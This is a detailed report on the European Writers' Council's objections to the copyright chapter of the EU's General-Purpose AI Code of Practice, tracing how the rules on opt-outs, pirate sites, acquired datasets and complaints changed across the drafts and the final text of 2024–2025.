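# The European Writers' Council and the copyright rules of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024–2025

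## The Code, the working group and what the EWC wanted from it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025, and independent experts wrote the text. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The copyright chapter mattered to authors because companies train these models on large amounts of other people's writing, and several authors' organisations joined the drafting. One of them, the European Writers' Council (EWC), asked the EU's Member States in July 2025 to improve the final Code or object to it.

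The EWC is a Brussels-based federation of national associations of writers and literary translators, all from the book sector. In February 2025, midway through the drafting, it had 50 associations in 32 countries with more than 220,000 authors, according to the European Writers' Council's *Joint Letter by 15 authors' and performers' organisations* (2025). The European Writers' Council's *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025) gives higher figures for July 2025, with 53 organisations in 35 countries and 250,000 writers and translators. It also names the EWC's representatives as Maïa Bensimon, Vice President; Nina George, Commissioner for Political Affairs; and Nicole Pfister Fetz, Secretary General. Between them they took part in all four working groups that the AI Office set up.

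Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright. Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, drafted the text for its copyright half, the copyright working group. The other three groups covered the assessment, mitigation and governance of "systemic risks", large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The AI Office's call for participants listed organisations of rightsholders (the holders of copyright or a related right) among those it wanted (European Commission, 2024). After each draft, participants could speak at online meetings of their working group or send written comments within two weeks (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

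| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office opens a public consultation and the call for participants |
| 18 September 2024 | Consultation closes |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary, online, with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with written comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May |
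| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for model providers begin to apply |

### From a legal duty to a list of measures

Training a model usually means copying works into a dataset, formatting them and processing them. As Verfassungsblog (2025) explained, this is generally illegal without a licence unless an exception applies. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Article 3 covers scientific research, and Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial companies. In the argument over the Code, "the text and data mining exception" means Article 4, which lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for this kind of analysis.

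A rightsholder can withdraw the Article 4 permission through an opt-out, which the law calls a rights reservation. Anyone who then wants to mine the work needs a licence, except researchers working under Article 3, to whom the opt-out does not apply. For material on the open web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to opt out. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. It works only if a crawler's operator chooses to obey it. It also applies to a website rather than to a copyrighted work, and a novelist cannot edit the robots.txt file of a bookshop or a library. Rightsholders can also opt out through metadata or a website's terms and conditions, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*.

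The AI Act builds on these rules. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. The Act does not specify what the policy must contain, so the copyright working group had to set that out, including how a provider's crawlers should treat opt-outs and what a provider should do about pirate sites and complaints. Article 53(1)(d) also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The AI Office wrote the training-content template for that summary separately from the Code.

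Providers can sign the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, but signing is not conclusive proof, because the Commission still assesses compliance case by case. A provider that doesn't sign has to use other adequate means to show that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. After xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, for example, the Commission said the company would have to demonstrate its copyright compliance in another way. The template is binding on providers whether or not they sign the Code.

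Courts, not the Code, decide whether a provider has infringed copyright, and an author can still sue a signatory. The EWC acknowledged in July 2025 that the Code does not interpret or change copyright law. The wording still mattered to authors because the Commission has said that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep their commitments, so the AI Office is less likely to check for a safeguard that the drafters left out.

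### What the EWC asked for in September 2024

The EWC set out its position in its answer to the consultation, before drafting began. It published the main points on 24 September 2024 as *EWC contribution to the AI Office consultation*. It also sent a joint submission with the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL) for Working Group 1 and Working Group 4, the group on governance.

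The EWC mainly argued that neither mining exception covers the training of general-purpose AI models, and generative models in particular. It based this on the wording of the provisions, how legislators had conceived them, and their purpose. It cited a study by Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober to support its view that collecting, storing and memorising works to build generative AI differs technically and legally from mining them. On this view, training without the author's consent infringes copyright whether or not the author has opted out. The EWC therefore called on the AI Office to have the scope of the exceptions clarified before the Code was drafted.

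The EWC also had a fallback position in case the authorities went on treating generative AI as text and data mining. It wanted measures to identify and respect opt-outs, to obtain authors' permission where needed, and to find and remove works whose authors had opted out. It also wanted recognition that the right to opt out belongs first of all to the author, since authors' contracts had generally not granted anyone rights over mining or AI. Most of the EWC's later dealings with the drafters concerned this fallback, although its main argument was that the opt-out system did not apply to generative AI.

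The EWC proposed a record-keeping rule it called "3W", which covered what content a provider used, title by title, where the content first came from, and when it was collected. The date matters because an author may opt out after a work has been copied. Suppose a company copies a novel in 2022, the author opts out in 2024, and the company then wants to use its stored copy to train a new model. Without a date for the copying and a fresh check for opt-outs, the author cannot tell whether the company respected the opt-out. The EWC argued that developers reuse existing works each time they build a new model, so the situation would recur. It wanted the records to start with whoever first collected the material, including research institutes that gather works under Article 3 and pass them to commercial partners.

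The EWC also sought protection for works published before the 2021 rules. Member States had until 7 June 2021 to write the directive into national law, although the EWC's text gives the cut-off as 7 June in some places and 5 or 6 July in others. Books from before then carry no machine-readable opt-out, because nobody had a reason to include one. The EWC estimated that there were about 13.5 million such books in Europe, counting all formats, and that adding opt-outs to them would cost the book market hundreds of millions of euros. It asked for a "time wall" that would exclude all these works from future mining and AI development, and it wanted developers to delete datasets compiled before the cut-off.

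That request combines two claims. The EWC had a solid argument that a company can hardly rely on the exception for copies of books it made before the exception existed. But the drafters could not have derived a time wall excluding older books from all later mining from existing law, because Article 26 of the directive applies the new rules to every work still in copyright on 7 June 2021, whatever its publication date. Providers could have agreed to a time wall voluntarily.

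### Whether the exception covers generative AI

The first argument against the EWC's central claim is the directive's definition of text and data mining, which covers "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until they capture statistical regularities in the text, which fits this definition fairly easily. The second argument comes from the 2024 AI Act, which requires model providers to look for and respect opt-outs under Article 4. The Article 4 exception applies only where rightsholders have not opted out. If training fell outside the exception, providers would need permission for every protected work and would have little reason to look for opt-outs. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) interpreted the law to mean that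 rightsholders who want their work online but not used for AI training must express a machine-readable reservation.

Authors' organisations replied that generative AI was, in the words of the fifteen signatories of the February 2025 letter, "clearly not on the table" when the EU adopted the exception. In March the EWC, CEATL and the European Federation of Journalists (EFJ) added an argument from the three-step test. This test allows copyright exceptions only in certain special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests. The three federations' *Not fit for purpose* (2025) complained that companies had ignored the test and that AI products were replacing the people whose work the companies had copied. Much therefore depends on whether broad wording from 2019 can cover a use that its drafters did not foresee,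 and on whether competition from a model's output counts against the copying done to train it.

Early rulings did not settle the matter. On 27 September 2024, three days before the kick-off plenary, a Hamburg court decided *Kneschke v LAION* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *EU copyright law roundup third trimester of 2024*, 2024). The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued a German non-profit for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset of images and captions. The court found for the non-profit under the research exception, so it did not have to decide how far Article 4 reaches. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for rightsholders, holding that OpenAI could not rely on the Article 4 exception for song lyrics that its models had memorised.

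The Commission has sided with the broad reading. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, insisted that AI training is covered by the exception, according to the think tank CEPA, while the European Parliament was exploring whether to make developers license copyrighted content. The February 2025 signatories pointed to a Council document in which several Member States questioned whether the exception applies to AI training. But Italy passed a law in 2025 that applies the mining exceptions to generative AI, which Euroconsumers (2026) quoted in a submission to the Commission's evaluation of the directive.

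The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the directive, and by early December 2026 it had not ruled. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian publisher of news websites brought over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges independently, proposed that they not answer the questions about training because they were hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and in Szpunar's view training is not an "online use" of press publications, which the publisher's right covers. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar addressed the issue for completeness and concluded that the exception generally permits training.

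Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepted that training involves reproducing protected works, a point in authors' favour. But he rejected the federations' March 2025 argument that the three-step test calls for a narrower reading of the exception. Under the exception, developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or get round technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs, according to Cornelißen's (2026) summary of the opinion in *EuGH-Gutachten*.

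This is the most authoritative statement so far, and it goes against the EWC. But it does not bind the Court, and Szpunar called some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional. If the judges follow his advice to leave those questions unanswered, the case will end without a ruling on training.

The EWC's request for clarity before drafting would have been hard to grant. Neither the AI Office nor the chairs could give a binding interpretation of the directive. The Budapest court did not refer its questions until April 2025, after the third draft had appeared, and the AI Act required a finished Code by the following month.

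### The public letters

After the second draft the EWC took its objections to the Commission in joint public letters:

- **19 February 2025**, to Virkkunen and Commissioner Glenn Micallef, on the second draft. The EWC signed with fourteen other organisations: CEATL for literary translators; EFJ and IFJ for journalists; ECSA for composers and songwriters; EVA for visual artists; FERA, FSE and SAA for screen directors, screenwriters and audiovisual authors; AEPO-ARTIS, EuroFIA, FIM, IAO and UVA for performers; and UNI MEI, which unites media and entertainment unions.
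- **21 March 2025**, to Virkkunen and the AI Board, the body that represents the Member States, on the third draft. The EWC signed with CEATL and EFJ. The letter bears the date 2024, an evident misprint.

In the March letter, the three federations said they represented over 550,000 authors. That is the sum of their separate memberships, so a translator whose association belongs to both the EWC and CEATL may be counted twice.

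The EWC's response to the first draft is harder to trace, because the record rests on later statements. The EWC lists no posts on the AI Act between its September 2024 contribution and the letter of 19 February. In July 2025 it said it had criticised the opacity of the process since November 2024, and the February signatories wrote that rightsholders had unanimously objected to the first draft's preference for robots.txt.

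## Opt-outs and web crawling

All three drafts of the Code required signatories to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, but asked only for "best efforts" to respect other machine-readable opt-outs. The final Code dropped that phrase and committed signatories to respecting other opt-outs, but only those that a standards body has adopted or that rightsholders and AI companies have agreed on in EU-level talks. Those talks had not produced a list by autumn 2026.

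### How the wording changed

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers that follow robots.txt | "will only employ" | "commit" to employing | "will" employ | "commit" to employ |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | "will make best efforts" | "best efforts", proportionate to size and capacities | "best efforts", for standardised or agreed protocols only | "commit" to identify and comply, for standardised or agreed protocols only |
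| Information about crawlers | "will make public" | "commit to making public" | "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain it | "appropriate measures", including publication |
| Summary of the copyright policy | no provision | "commit to making publicly available" | "encouraged" to publish | "encouraged" to publish |
| Keeping opted-out content findable in search | "will take appropriate measures" | "encouraged" | "encouraged" | "encouraged", for direct effects on indexing |

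The first draft covered any appropriate machine-readable opt-out, whether it applied to a whole source or to a single work. The Commission would also chair talks on standards and could then publish the methods it expected providers to honour. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, kept the broad coverage but replaced the Commission's role with encouragement to join voluntary discussions.

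*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard) narrowed the "best efforts" promise to two kinds of protocol. The first had to come from a cross-industry standards process. The second had to be state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks. Authors therefore had a weak promise covering a few methods that nobody had yet listed. The final text kept much the same limits but turned the promise into a full commitment.

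The law has no "best efforts" standard. In *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the duty to respect an opt-out under Article 4 is absolute, so a company training in the EU could comply with the draft Code and still lose the protection of the exception. This supported the authors' complaint that the draft set a weaker standard than the law.

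### What the EWC objected to

The EWC's main complaint was that robots.txt leaves the opt-out to website owners rather than authors. In their March 2025 letter, CEATL, EFJ and the EWC called the protocol "neither suitable for every type of work nor accessible for every author". They added that crawlers were known to ignore such opt-outs, and that the drafters still preferred robots.txt despite repeated examples of its failings.

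COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, usually argues for broader copyright exceptions, but it agreed with much of this. In *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, it noted that robots.txt is of limited use for music and film, which mostly circulate outside the open web. It also saw a more basic defect in robots.txt, which was that a site owner could not use the file to refuse AI training as such and had to name each crawler instead. Whenever a company launched or renamed a crawler, the owner had to find out and edit the file.

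The first two drafts required companies to publish the names of their crawlers. The third called only for "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain information about crawlers, and gave publication as an example. The three federations objected that this did not oblige providers to publish crawler names and functions consistently. The final text largely resolved this objection. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how they handle robots.txt, and must offer rightsholders a way to receive updates automatically. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* concluded that the drafters had abandoned all public disclosure commitments, but the wording on crawlers contradicts this. The AI Office also asks every provider for the names of its crawlers in a separate template on training content.

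The drafters did not restore the duty to publish a summary of the copyright policy, although the federations had warned that without it authors would not know which opt-outs a company recognised. The final Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to publish information about the other measures they use to respect opt-outs. An author still cannot find out whether a company has registered a particular opt-out. No version of the Code required providers to confirm this, and neither of the two public letters mentioned it.

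The EWC was less successful on search. It feared that authors and publishers who opted out of AI training would become harder to find. The March letter said that, for this reason, German public broadcasters had decided not to use robots.txt to opt out. A site can block one crawler and allow another, so the risk is greatest when a company uses the same crawler for search and AI. The first draft required companies with search engines to prevent such harm, but from the second draft on, the Code only encouraged them to. The final wording is narrower still. It covers only direct effects on indexing, and a page can stay in a search index while dropping far down the results.

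The EWC also objected to lighter duties for small firms. The second draft exempted them from seven of its sixteen performance indicators, which were records and other evidence the AI Office could use to check compliance. In the February 2025 letter, the EWC and its co-signatories argued that this would mislead small companies into thinking the law did not fully apply to them, and so expose them to lawsuits. They wanted duties to depend on the model's capacity, not the company's size. The March letter added that authors are one-person businesses and get no such relief.

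For opt-outs, however, the exemptions were minor. Small firms still had to obey robots.txt and list the other opt-outs they honoured, and the only opt-out indicator they were exempt from concerned records of standards meetings. More importantly, their "best efforts" could be proportionate to their size. The third draft removed the indicators, and with them the exemptions, but kept a general statement that duties should be proportionate. The final text applies that statement only to commitments that call for proportionate measures. The opt-out commitments do not call for them, so a start-up that signs the Code has the same duty as Google to respect opt-outs.

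### A novel on a retailer's website

Suppose a publisher puts an opt-out in a novel's e-book edition, on the imprint page that carries the copyright notice. A retailer shows the book's opening pages, including the imprint, free on its website. The retailer's robots.txt allows all crawlers, and the author cannot change it. A signatory's crawler then reaches the page.

In every version, the crawler can follow robots.txt and still copy the sample, because the file contains no prohibition, so the author has to rely on the rule for other opt-outs.

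Under the first draft, the company would have had to make best efforts to find and respect the sentence in the imprint, if a sentence in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. The company could have replied that the industry had no widely used standard for reading imprints. The second draft would have led to the same argument, except that a small company could have made less effort.

Under both the third draft and the final Code, the company would probably have no duty to look for the sentence, since a line of prose is not a standardised or generally agreed protocol. The publisher could improve the author's position by also recording the opt-out in metadata, using a protocol that meets the Code's conditions. A signatory whose crawler found this metadata would have to comply with it. But if the metadata were only in the e-book file, a crawler reading the retailer's web page might never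 find it.

The final Code therefore gives this author less on paper than the first draft did, even though it uses the strongest verb. In practice the difference may be small, because "best efforts" to detect an undefined range of opt-outs would have been hard to enforce. The author also keeps whatever rights the directive gives. The final text states that rightsholders may still opt out in any appropriate manner, so the author could argue in court that the imprint was enough.

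### The replies

According to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the chair defended the draft by arguing that robots.txt was the only technical solution in wide use, and therefore the only one companies could fully commit to. COMMUNIA accepted robots.txt as a minimum for the time being, but objected that any better standard would automatically receive a weaker commitment. It proposed that companies commit to all standardised opt-outs as they emerged, and suggested that the AI Office keep a list of them.

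The chair had a good reason to start with robots.txt, since a company cannot program a crawler to obey a method that nobody has defined. But that did not justify a weaker commitment on methods that standards bodies might adopt later, and the drafters conceded this point in July.

Culture Action Europe's *AI code of practice* reported on the working group's first meeting, on 21 November 2024, without naming speakers. Rightsholders wanted AI companies to recognise opt-outs in website terms, public declarations and registries, and to use content-recognition technology to remove protected works from datasets. Company representatives called opt-outs for individual works unfeasible. They wanted to finish the rules under the AI Act, "nothing more, nothing less", and said the AI Office was not a copyright enforcer.

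The companies' argument about scope is weak here, because the AI Act doesn't limit the duty to respect opt-outs to robots.txt. A Code that covered only robots.txt would have required less than the Act does. The objection about feasibility was stronger, because the same novel can appear on many websites, and a crawler may find nothing on the page that reliably identifies the rightsholder.

Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, thought the rules already went too far. Its paper *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright problem* (2025) estimated that opt-outs covered 25–30% of all online content and that the share was rising. It argued that companies would lose training data or face the cost of negotiating with millions of rightsholders, which start-ups could not afford. It also considered the findability measure contradictory, because a company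 should collect opted-out pages for its search engine but keep them away from its AI models.

Most of this argument is against the directive, which the Code's drafters had no power to change, and Bruegel did call for a fundamental revision of EU copyright law. Bruegel also criticized the Code itself, for its findability measure. After the final text appeared, Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) argued that the measure went beyond copyright law and might soon be obsolete as search engines and AI answers merged. The measure does have some basis in a recital of the directive, cited in the second draft, under which opting out of mining should not affect other uses of a work.

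COMMUNIA also disagreed with rightsholders on some points. It accepted that a company should remove an opted-out work from its datasets and not train new models on it, but it opposed any duty to make existing models "unlearn" the work, which it considered technically impossible. It also wanted the drafters to delete the second draft's measures against infringing output, arguing that they went beyond the AI Act and could hinder lawful uses of AI models.

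### The search for agreed opt-outs

The final Code left the Commission to organise the talks on other protocols. The Commission opened a consultation and later extended its deadline from 9 to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* (2026). SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reported that the Commission planned to hold workshops, publish a list of generally agreed opt-outs and review the list at least every two years. The consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*.

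The first workshop, in June 2026, also ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. Writing on a technology-industry blog, de Champris (2026) argued in *Copyright & AI* that none of the seven protocols was fit for purpose. De Champris singled out two that the Commission was considering with particular attention: the TDM Reservation Protocol, developed by French publishers, and a protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group. The broader objection was that metadata attached to individual files can be altered, is routinely stripped out, and cannot reliably show who owns a work. These weaknesses are real, and they hurt authors too, since stripping the metadata from a copy also removes the opt-out.

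A registry could avoid this problem. In July 2026, the European Commission said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* that it was finishing a study of a registry of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints. Software computes a fingerprint from the content, so a company could in principle recognise the novel in the example wherever it found a copy, regardless of the retailer's robots.txt. A registry would also mean more work for authors, as one participant objected at the November 2024 meeting. The Commission added that any solution must respect the Berne Convention, the treaty that bars states from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration.

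In September 2026 the Commission opened a wider consultation on copyright, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The open-licensing organisation Creative Commons told the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October, that there was still no agreed opt-out standard and that existing tools such as robots.txt were not being respected. It also proposed an EU registry.

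AI companies made faster progress on robots.txt. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a single instruction that tells all crawlers not to collect a site's content for AI training. All four promised to support it by 2027. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explained that site owners would no longer have to keep adding crawlers to a list, which addresses the defect that COMMUNIA had identified two years earlier. The proposal has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard. If the IETF adopts it in a new version of robots.txt, the Code will require signatories to follow it, provided the IETF shows that the new version is workable for both AI companies and rightsholders.

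The new instruction still leaves the decision with the website's owner. An author might more easily persuade a retailer to add a few lines than to maintain a long list, but the retailer can refuse. The proposal also lacks a separate instruction for search, which Cooper considered a notable omission because Google and Microsoft dominate the market. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that, at Google, the opt-out will also cover the use of web pages to support Gemini's answers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, the Commission was asking publishers whether a separate Google opt-out for AI search was adequate, with replies due by 28 August.

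Courts have begun to consider whether an opt-out in ordinary language is machine-readable. In *Kneschke v LAION*, the website that hosted the photograph had prohibited automated copying in its written terms. The Hamburg court suggested in 2024, without deciding the point, that this could be enough. In December 2025 the appeal court held that the terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. Because that ruling depended on the technology of the time, a similar sentence in an e-book's imprint might count as machine-readable for a crawler built in 2026. González Otero, discussing the case in *AI and copyright*, argued that the debate had moved on to how an opt-out can become "machine-actionable", meaning that software can act on it as well as read it.

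The Commission's July reply left it to the Court of Justice to decide what counts as a valid opt-out. The Court may not address this soon, since Szpunar has advised the judges not to answer the questions about AI training in the *Like Company* case.

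## Pirated books, acquired datasets and complaints

The final Code commits signatories to keeping their crawlers away from pirate sites that European courts or authorities have identified. It has no specific rule for companies that download pirated books without a crawler, and it doesn't require signatories to check training datasets they get from third parties. The drafters brought the provision on complaints closer to what authors wanted. The first draft only encouraged companies to accept complaints, while the final text requires signatories to act on them, although it does not specify any remedy.

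| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | "commit to ensure" it for all mining | "reasonable and proportionate efforts" for all mining | no bypassing of paywalls when crawling | no bypassing of paywalls when crawling |
| Pirate sites | "reasonable measures", with the Watch List as an example | "reasonable and proportionate measures", for widely known sites | "reasonable efforts", for sites recognised by courts or authorities | "commit" to exclude sites recognised by courts or authorities |
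| Third-party datasets | "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | due diligence, assurances and sample checks | "reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | no duty to check |
| Contact point | "encouraged" | "commit" | "will" | "commit" |
| Complaints | "encouraged" | about the use of specific works; small firms exempt | about breaches of the Code; company may refuse unfounded or excessive ones | about breaches of the Code; company must act within a reasonable time |

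### Which pirate sites count

Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), signatories were to exclude pirated sources from their crawling, for example by skipping websites on the Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. The Commission compiles this list from reports by companies and other stakeholders. COMMUNIA objected that the list contains no findings of illegality and has no legal effect. A later edition, the European Commission's *Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List* (2025), includes the same caveats. It also covers social media, e-commerce platforms and hosting providers, so a company that skipped every listed website could have lost a good deal of lawful material.

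The second draft dropped the list and instead covered "widely known" websites that offered infringing content "on a commercial scale" and had no substantial legitimate uses. COMMUNIA welcomed the change but wanted companies to publish the names of the sites they excluded. The draft only required them to document those names, and it exempted small firms.

In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard added the condition that a court or public authority in the European Economic Area must have recognised a site as a pirate site. The Swedish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance warned in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025) that court cases take so long that companies could scrape a great many sites before any ruling. In the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025), Peukert and Castets-Renard replaced "reasonable efforts" with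 a firm commitment but kept the need for official recognition. The text also included a promise of an EU web page linking to the national lists of such sites.

A company can follow a rule based on official lists without judging for itself whether a site is illegal. However, the rule does not protect authors from a new pirate site, or an old one at a new address, until a court or authority has identified it as illegal.

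The EWC focused on the words "commercial scale". In their March 2025 letter, CEATL, EFJ and EWC wrote that most pirate sites, especially for books and audiobooks, claim to be non-commercial, and that the draft implicitly allowed the use of these sites. In July, the EWC repeated that such sites "seem to be 'permitted'" under the final Code.

The Code does not define "commercial scale", but the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which the final Code lists among the most relevant copyright laws, offers guidance. Recital 14 of the directive describes acts on a commercial scale as those carried out for direct or indirect economic or commercial advantage, which would normally exclude acts by consumers in good faith. A site that gives books away and calls itself non-commercial can therefore still be operating on a commercial scale if it earns money from advertising. Donations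 might also count, but this is less certain.

The EWC's objection is strongest for a site whose operators gain nothing from it. Even for such a site, the Code does not give permission to use the books, because the text and data mining exception still requires lawful access. The federations also cited the Court of Justice's 2014 ruling in *ACI Adam*, which held that the private copying exception does not cover copies made from unlawful sources. That case concerned a different exception, but it supports their view that a company cannot make a pirated book lawful by mining it.

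### The argument over lawful access

The first draft had a rule on pirate sites and a broader commitment that signatories would ensure they had lawful access to any protected content they mined, however they obtained it. The second draft reduced this broader commitment to "reasonable and proportionate efforts".

According to COMMUNIA, rightsholders at the working group's meeting said the new wording lowered the protection the directive gave them, while others feared it would narrow the exception. COMMUNIA argued that a company might meet the directive's condition simply by not using illegal means to access a work. It said a duty to ensure lawful access in advance would add a requirement, and that only the Court of Justice could decide what "lawfully accessible" means.

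The drafters could still have required companies to meet the directive's condition, whatever the Court decides it means. COMMUNIA's reading also leaves a problem with pirate sites, since anyone can open a free pirate library without bypassing a paywall. Szpunar's opinion treats obviously illegal sources as off limits.

From the third draft on, the measure on lawful access covered only crawling, through the rule on pirate sites and a ban on getting round technical barriers such as paywalls. The EWC and some forty other cultural organisations protested on 28 March 2025 in a joint statement, *WE ALL can't support THIS* (European Writers' Council, 2025). They argued that companies could satisfy the draft by respecting access controls and avoiding "a narrow and incomplete set of piracy sites", although the law makes lawful access a condition of the exception. Even Bruegel (2025), which considered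 the third draft too restrictive on copyright, agreed that companies should not train models on pirated content.

### LibGen under each version

Library Genesis, or LibGen, is a pirate library of books and academic papers. The March letter referred to allegations that Meta had used LibGen's 7.5 million books for a language model. Authors suing Meta in the United States said that the company had downloaded pirated books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that does not use a web crawler. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, but the case shows how each version would have applied to a signatory that did what the plaintiffs alleged.

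The first draft would have required a signatory to take reasonable measures to keep its crawler off LibGen's website, whether or not LibGen was on the Watch List, because the list was only an example. LibGen was certainly well known, but under the second draft the signatory would also have had to consider whether it operated on a commercial scale.

The third draft and the final Code both depend on official recognition that a site infringes copyright. In March 2019, in a case brought by the publishers Elsevier and Springer Nature, a Paris court ordered French internet providers to block LibGen addresses. A signatory would therefore find it hard to claim that no European court has dealt with LibGen. It could still argue that the order covered particular addresses and not a newer copy of the site. Under the final text, it could also dispute whether the court had found persistent and repeated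 infringement on a commercial scale.

If the signatory downloads the whole library by BitTorrent, the rule on pirate sites does not apply in any version, because it covers only crawling. The first two drafts would still have covered the download through their general measures on lawful access. The third draft would have required the signatory to make reasonable efforts to find out whether any material crawled from the web had been collected in line with robots.txt, but that check does not address whether books were pirated. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that monitor lobbying, reported the NGO Open Future's view that the third draft left the downloading of pirated books outside the Code.

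The final text did not close this gap. Signatories must still implement a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and an author could argue that a company that downloads LibGen has broken that general commitment. The first draft would have given the author a more direct argument. The rule's restriction to crawling is therefore a bigger problem for book authors than the words "commercial scale", because the rule still would not cover BitTorrent downloads if those words were removed.

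### Datasets from someone else

A company can also train on material that another organisation has collected. The first draft required signatories to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for such a dataset, and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs. COMMUNIA wanted the drafters to exempt datasets under free licences unless the parties had negotiated an individual contract. Without such a contract, it said, the model provider should remain responsible for finding and respecting opt-outs.

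The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described the checks in more detail. For a private dataset, a signatory had to seek assurances about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access and compliance with the mining exceptions, and check whether those assurances were plausible. If it could not get sufficient assurances, especially for public datasets, it had to read the dataset's description and analyse random samples. The draft required only reasonable and proportionate efforts and ruled out any duty to check every work.

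According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft argued in lobby papers that the measures on datasets and lawful access would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". This was an overstatement, because the second draft required a company to investigate its suppliers and keep records but did not change what an author or a company has to prove in court. A company that relies on an exception already generally has to show that it meets the conditions. The companies had a stronger practical argument, because the buyer of a huge collection of web pages may have no reliable way to find out who owns each text. Checking a sample would have missed many infringements, but it could have exposed a dataset made up largely of pirated novels.

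The third draft replaced due diligence on acquired datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawlers that collected the material had followed robots.txt. A signatory could check the supplier's website or send a request. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, thought the draft's changes as a whole would make the Code more practical for businesses. But signatories no longer had to ask about pirated copies, other kinds of opt-out or the mining exception that the supplier had relied on.

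The last omission mattered to the EWC because research institutes collect works under Article 3 and pass them to commercial partners. The federations complained in March that the drafters had ignored this reuse. The second draft had partly addressed it by requiring the assurances to cover the limits of both Article 3 and Article 4.

CEATL, EFJ and EWC also objected to the disclaimer about checking individual works. They wrote that authors had to attach an opt-out to every book, article or translation, while AI companies did not even have to clarify the rights in each work they acquired. They cited a report by the computer scientist Sebastian Stober to support their claim that keeping such records was "almost trivially simple".

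The drafters then deleted the dataset measure. According to COMMUNIA, the chair said at the last plenary session that they were considering this because all categories of stakeholders had criticised the due diligence obligations. All of them may have done so, but that does not explain the deletion, since authors' organisations publicly called for stronger checks. In July the EWC listed the removal among its most critical points.

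For material crawled by third parties, the final Code contains only a reminder that copyright law still applies when signatories use it. A signatory that crawls a website itself, or hires someone to do so, must follow the site's robots.txt file. If it acquires a dataset that another organisation independently collected from the same site, the Code does not require it to ask whether that organisation followed the file. The signatory may still be liable for infringement, but the author has to discover the use and bring a case.

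### Making a complaint

The first draft "encouraged" signatories to name a contact point and set up a complaint procedure. The second draft made both compulsory, but exempted small firms from the complaint procedure. A rightsholder could complain that a company had trained on a specific work without authorisation, if no exception applied.

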